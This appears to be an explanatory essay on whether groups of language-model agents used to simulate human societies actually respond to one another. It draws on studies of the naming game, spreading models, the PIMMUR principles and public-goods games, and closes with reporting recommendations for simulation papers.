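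Cooperating out of habit works only as long as the partners cooperate too. An agent that negotiates with strangers for a customer can't rely on that. A partner that discovers the habit can take everything, as the defector did when it won 50 to 0. Tests in which agents meet only copies of themselves can't reveal this weakness.

Unresponsive cooperation isn't evidence of reciprocity, which requires agents to cooperate less with those that defect. A norm further requires that agents follow it partly because they expect others to, and agents usually treat violators differently. Five copies of a model that each catch 10 tons of fish because they all did the same calculation could share a lake indefinitely without having a norm. A positive synergy score or a friendly exchange of messages wouldn't establish a norm either, since agents can produce both without affecting each other's choices.

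An agent that keeps cooperating after a defection may still be responsive. It may have taken a single defection for a mistake, or it may be playing a game such as Harmony, where defecting never raises its payoff. Researchers would need to see it keep cooperating with a persistent defector, in a game where defecting would raise its payoff, before calling its cooperation unconditional.

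## What low responsiveness means for simulated societies

Researchers use groups of language model agents as stand-ins for people to study how rumors spread, opinions divide, norms form or market prices settle. In each case, what one person does changes what others do. People pass on a rumor because someone told them, and a seller cuts a price because a rival did. If simulated agents don't respond to each other, the group's behavior is only the sum of what each would have done alone, and the network that connects them has no effect.

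### A small spreading model

Suppose every agent has k contacts and shares a post with probability β for each contact that shares it. If the network has no loops, one agent that starts sharing leads on average to

1 + kβ / (1 − (k − 1)β)

sharers, including itself. The first sharer reaches k contacts, and each later one reaches k − 1 new ones. The formula holds as long as (k − 1)β is below 1. Above that, a single post can spread through a large part of the network.

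| β | Sharers with two contacts each | Sharers with four contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 13.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Doubling the number of contacts produces seven times as many sharers at β = 0.3 but has no effect at β = 0. In that case, if 1% of 1,000 agents would share the post without any influence from others, ten agents share it on any network. If 60% would, 600 share it, and the post looks viral even though it hasn't spread from one agent to another.

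In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured the response of agents running Mistral 7B, a small open model, rather than assuming a value of β. They told an agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, asked whether it would share the post too, and repeated each question 200 times. The agents' response depended on how many contacts they had, as well as the proportion who had shared the post. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, agents shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, they shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Content mattered most when agents had few contacts. With one of three contacts sharing, agents shared a post in favor of gun ownership 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

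Baumann and Starnini used these probabilities to predict how posts would spread among 1,000 agents. The predictions closely matched full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were much less accurate. The method worked because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. Agents that also read what their contacts write would be harder to measure. The agents were prompted to maximize engagement, which may be why they responded so strongly to popularity.

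### What PIMMUR requires

*The PIMMUR Principles*, first published in September 2025, sets six requirements for simulations of people and takes its name from their initials. Agents should differ from each other (profile), influence and respond to each other (interaction), and keep a memory over time (memory). Prompts should not steer agents toward the expected result (minimal control), and agents should not be able to guess the experiment's purpose (unawareness). Researchers should compare the outcome with data about people, not only with a theoretical model (realism).

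Of the 39 papers in the pilot review, 35 broke at least one of these rules. A 2026 version extends the review to 576 simulations from 350 papers. When six models were given the instructions from these simulations and asked what the experiment was about, they identified the experiment in 65% of the simulations on average, and in 84% of those about conformity.

A simulation fails the interaction requirement if the researcher makes up what the other agents did. In a 2025 study of herd behavior by Cho and colleagues, for example, the prompt told a single agent how many others had chosen each answer, but there were no others. *The PIMMUR Principles* also faults a 2023 study by De Marzo and colleagues in which agents joined a social network one at a time and read how many friends each member had. This case is debatable because earlier agents' choices had produced those numbers, and the principles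 allow agents to influence each other through a shared environment.

The reviewers checked whether one agent's output could reach another, not whether it changed what the other agent did. A simulation in which every agent reads all the others' messages and ignores them would pass. Conversely, an agent that reads that ten peers chose A may respond strongly even though the peers don't exist, so Cho and colleagues' design can measure a response, much like a replay with an edited message. It can't show feedback, because the invented peers' choices stay the same whatever the agent does.

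### Five simulations run again

To find out whether the rules matter, the authors of *The PIMMUR Principles* reran five published simulations with designs that followed them:

| Simulation | Main change | Original design | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believed it | 32.8% |
| Relationships among three agents | Agents had personalities and talked, instead of reading who liked whom | 60.7% of groups were balanced | 34.4% |
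| Retelling a message 15 times | Removed an instruction to be accurate | Meaning was lost slowly | Meaning was lost faster |
| Following a majority | Agents talked with peers instead of reading a count | More agents switched | Fewer agents switched |
| Growth of a social network | Newcomers talked with members instead of reading their number of friends | A few members had many friends | No detectable difference |

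A group of three is balanced if all are friends, all are enemies, or two friends have a common enemy.

The first and third reruns removed an instruction, so they are evidence about steering rather than interaction. When the changes were tested separately in the groups of three, letting agents interact barely changed the share of balanced groups. Adding personalities lowered it by 14 percentage points, and hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered it by 26. Agents often cited the theory of social balance in their reasoning when the purpose was obvious, but when it wasn't, an agent with two friends who disliked each other usually stayed friends with both.

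That leaves the herd experiment as the only evidence that a lack of interaction distorted a result. The odds of switching to the peers' answer differed by a factor of 1.54 between the two designs. But in the new design, the agent had a four-turn conversation and wasn't told how many peers favored the answer, so it may have switched less often because the signal was weaker. The reruns are therefore good evidence that leading instructions and recognizable experiments distort results, but weak evidence that a lack of interaction does. Requiring interaction still makes sense, because a simulation without it can't show its effects.

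### Do agents invent conventions or recall them?

The best-known claim that a simulated population produced something new concerns the naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked the two agents in each pair to choose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five interactions, and their prompts did not mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15.

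In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the agents may have been repeating what they learned about such games in training. They showed the rules to 14 models. Most recognized a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, and some also predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the results can't show whether the agents developed a convention or reproduced a familiar finding. They also point out that the simulation's code keeps only the last matched word after a success, which makes repetition almost automatic.

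Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this rule is a standard part of the game and doesn't explain how pairs that agreed on different letters reached a consensus. All the models they asked said they were playing against a single opponent. If agents had followed the textbook advice for that case and stuck with their first successful letter, the population would have stayed divided. Agents also can't predict which letter will win just from knowing the game.

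The paper's best argument that its agents had not simply memorized the outcome comes from experiments in which some agents always played a different letter from the established one. Once there were enough of these agents, all the others switched, whereas agents that had memorized the outcome would have ignored them. The share needed was as small as 2%, or one agent in 48, for Llama 3 70B and as large as 67% for Llama 2 70B.

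This rules out a memorized outcome but not a memorized strategy, since an agent that had learned to repeat a letter after a success and switch after a failure would also follow the minority. Such an agent would still be responding to its partners, and the original study has direct evidence that its agents responded to theirs. In a version with only the letters Q and M, the study measured what Llama 3.1 70B chose after each possible first interaction. If the agent had played Q and its partner M, it chose M next 95.1% of the time. If both had played Q, it chose M 0.3% of the time. The agent's own move was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the partner's move and the resulting payoff. Assuming the partner was equally likely to play either letter, its influence was 0.84 bits out of a possible 1, by the measure from the section on replays.

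So these agents did respond to each other, wherever their strategy came from. Its source matters more for conclusions about people, who may not use the same strategy. But people also learn from research. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite evidence that economics students reach the equilibrium in coordination games more often than others do.

### A test that would decide it

Agents may also agree because they share a preference. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, which individual agents preferred before their first interaction. They shuffled the letters for each agent in every interaction to avoid a similar bias toward the first item in a list.

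*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) shows how much this precaution matters. The study ran a similar game with 12 small open models, at first giving every agent the same list of ten names. Six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. In the five of these with saved records, both agents chose the first name on the list in each of the first 20 interactions. When each agent had its own shuffled list, these five models took 75 to 129 interactions to reach a convention, so the agents had to adjust to each other. They still settled on the same name as before, so a shared preference probably determined which name won.

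In large populations, a shared preference can determine the outcome. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses simulations by Flint and colleagues in which every population above a certain size that reached consensus chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Agents in such a population can respond strongly to each other, but repeating the simulation won't reveal it because every run ends the same way.

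Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that the models can't have seen. It would be easier to change the familiar game so that the memorized behavior loses points. Researchers could reward agents for choosing different letters and use new, meaningless labels in each run. Agents that kept matching would be following a script instead of responding to the payoffs. To test whether agents also respond to their partners, researchers could replace an agent's memory with one from a population that had settled on another label. An agent that responds to its partners would adopt that label instead of following its own preference.

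Bin Tareaf did reward mismatching, but reports only that convention formation was "not reversed" and treats this as a sign of robustness. If "not reversed" means that agents kept matching when matching lost them points, the result is evidence of a script or a shared preference instead.

The same study has a clearer test in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing if the offer is rejected, and people tend to reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for rejecting and showed them a fixed series of offers. Only one model, the reasoning-trained R1-Distill, rejected nearly all offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. It applied the usual human threshold even though rejecting would have earned it more points. Larger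 models may do better, but the result shows that an agent can behave like a person without responding to its situation.

### Adding one rule at a time

Even if agents respond to each other, their responses may not cause the collective result. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) test proposed causes by adding a one-sentence rule to every agent's profile and comparing the outcome with an otherwise identical simulation. They tried 23 rules in four simulated worlds. For 12 of them, the average effect was in the predicted direction and its 90% interval excluded zero.

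One simulated world was a block of 32 homes over 20 half-year periods. With no added rule, 5.8% of white households and 3.4% of Black households left per period, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. The gap grew to 6.0 points when the rule, a sentence in every profile, was that the family would rather not live where most neighbors were not its own kind. It shrank to 0.7 points when the rule was that the family wanted its children to grow up among different kinds of people.

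In another world, 16 agents played a public goods game in groups of four that changed every round. Between rounds, each agent saw what the members of its last group had contributed. The rule "You tend to do what the people around you were doing" raised average contributions by 1.76 credits, from a baseline of 5.93. The effect was already there in the first round, before any agent had seen what others gave. The sentence itself must have made agents more generous, so the increase is not evidence of contagion.

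Contagion may still have added to the effect in later rounds. Repeating the comparison with contributions hidden between rounds could test this. If the rule raised contributions by 1.8 credits when agents saw each other's contributions and by 1.5 when they didn't, seeing them would account for only 0.3 credits of the increase. Liu and colleagues note that testing for contagion requires a separate intervention of this kind.

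In a third world, agents could punish each other for contributing too little. Such punishment keeps contributions high in experiments with people, but agents that had just been punished contributed no more in the next round than the others. Adding a sentence about being willing to spend money to make a point raised punishments per game from 6.7 to about 22, but agents contributed slightly less often. Bin Tareaf found that allowing punishment lowered final contributions in four of nine models. Most agents in both studies readily punished others, but punishment didn't have the effect it has on people.

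In the fourth world, groups discussed a question until they agreed. A rule about saying what one really thinks increased discussion to two and a half times the baseline, but opinions did not become more extreme. More discussion is therefore not evidence that agents influence each other more.

The position of a rule in the prompt also mattered. When a sentence about contributing what one expects others to contribute came at the end of the profile, it raised the share of rounds with a contribution by 12 percentage points. Moving it near the beginning removed about two-thirds of this effect.

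### Agents that follow too readily

Agents that respond too much also make a simulation unrealistic. In the spreading model with four contacts, raising β from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the average number of sharers from 3 to 13. If agents are slightly easier to influence than people, a simulation can greatly overestimate how far a rumor spreads.

*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) finds that agents in naming games tend to repeat whatever makes up the majority of their memory, and that larger models do so more strongly. In populations that mix models, the stronger model's convention takes over. Opinions in the discussion groups described earlier also converged, far more than those of agents working alone. If agents quickly adopt the majority view, a simulation can't produce a lasting minority or a divided society. Switching to a larger model may make this problem worse.

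Studies of committed minorities have found that models respond both too much and too little. Bin Tareaf cites an experiment in which groups of people abandoned a convention once the committed minority reached 21% to 25%. Of the seven models with a measurable threshold, two switched at 20% and five needed at least 30%. In two other models, even a minority of 40% never overturned the convention.

Making agents more independent in general is a hard way to correct this. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites research in which step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to follow a wrong consensus but also less likely to accept a right one. Other research it cites found that agents adopt wrong answers more often from sources that seem similar to themselves. An agent may therefore follow some groups too readily and others not readily enough. A simulation needs agents that respond as people do in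 the same situation, and the agents in the network dilemma described earlier did not.

### Uses that don't require a response

People usually answer surveys separately, so agents that predict their answers don't need to respond to each other. Bin Tareaf cites a project that built agents from interviews with about a thousand people. The agents reproduced those people's survey answers but did worse in economic games where players interact. Other studies found demographic biases in simulated public opinion, so researchers still have to check predictions against real answers.

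Agents' first moves are similar to people's, because there are no earlier moves to respond to. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of 11 models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Researchers can therefore use agents to predict how people will begin a game, or to find unclear instructions before recruiting participants. Agents are much less reliable for predicting what happens after people have seen each other's choices.

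Researchers can also use simulations to study the agents themselves. *The PIMMUR Principles* does not apply its rules to such studies. On Moltbook, for example, a lack of response is a finding about the agents rather than a flaw in the research.

### What a simulation paper should report

A paper that attributes a result to interaction between agents should report:

- The full prompts, model versions and settings, and what each agent read before each decision, including which parts came from other agents. The reviewers for *The PIMMUR Principles* found empty code repositories and incomplete prompts even among papers that claimed to share them. *ODD+LLM* (2026) is one proposal for specifying agents' behavior so that others can reproduce a simulation.
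- How an agent's choice changes when others act differently, measured by replaying decisions. The replays should vary both the number of contacts and the share that acted. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) scores a peer's influence on a model's decisions from 0 to 1 after allowing for random variation and for the model's own leanings.
- What happens when agents can't see each other's output, when they see recorded output from another run, and when the researcher rewires the network. If the result stays the same in all three cases, interaction did not produce it.
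- Whether the result survives reworded prompts, new labels and a different order of options. In Bin Tareaf's study, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B.
- Whether the models recognize the experiment, and what they do when the payoffs no longer favor the familiar result.
- How closely the agents match people over the whole course of the simulation, with the acceptable difference fixed in advance.
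- How many separate societies the researchers ran, and with how many models.
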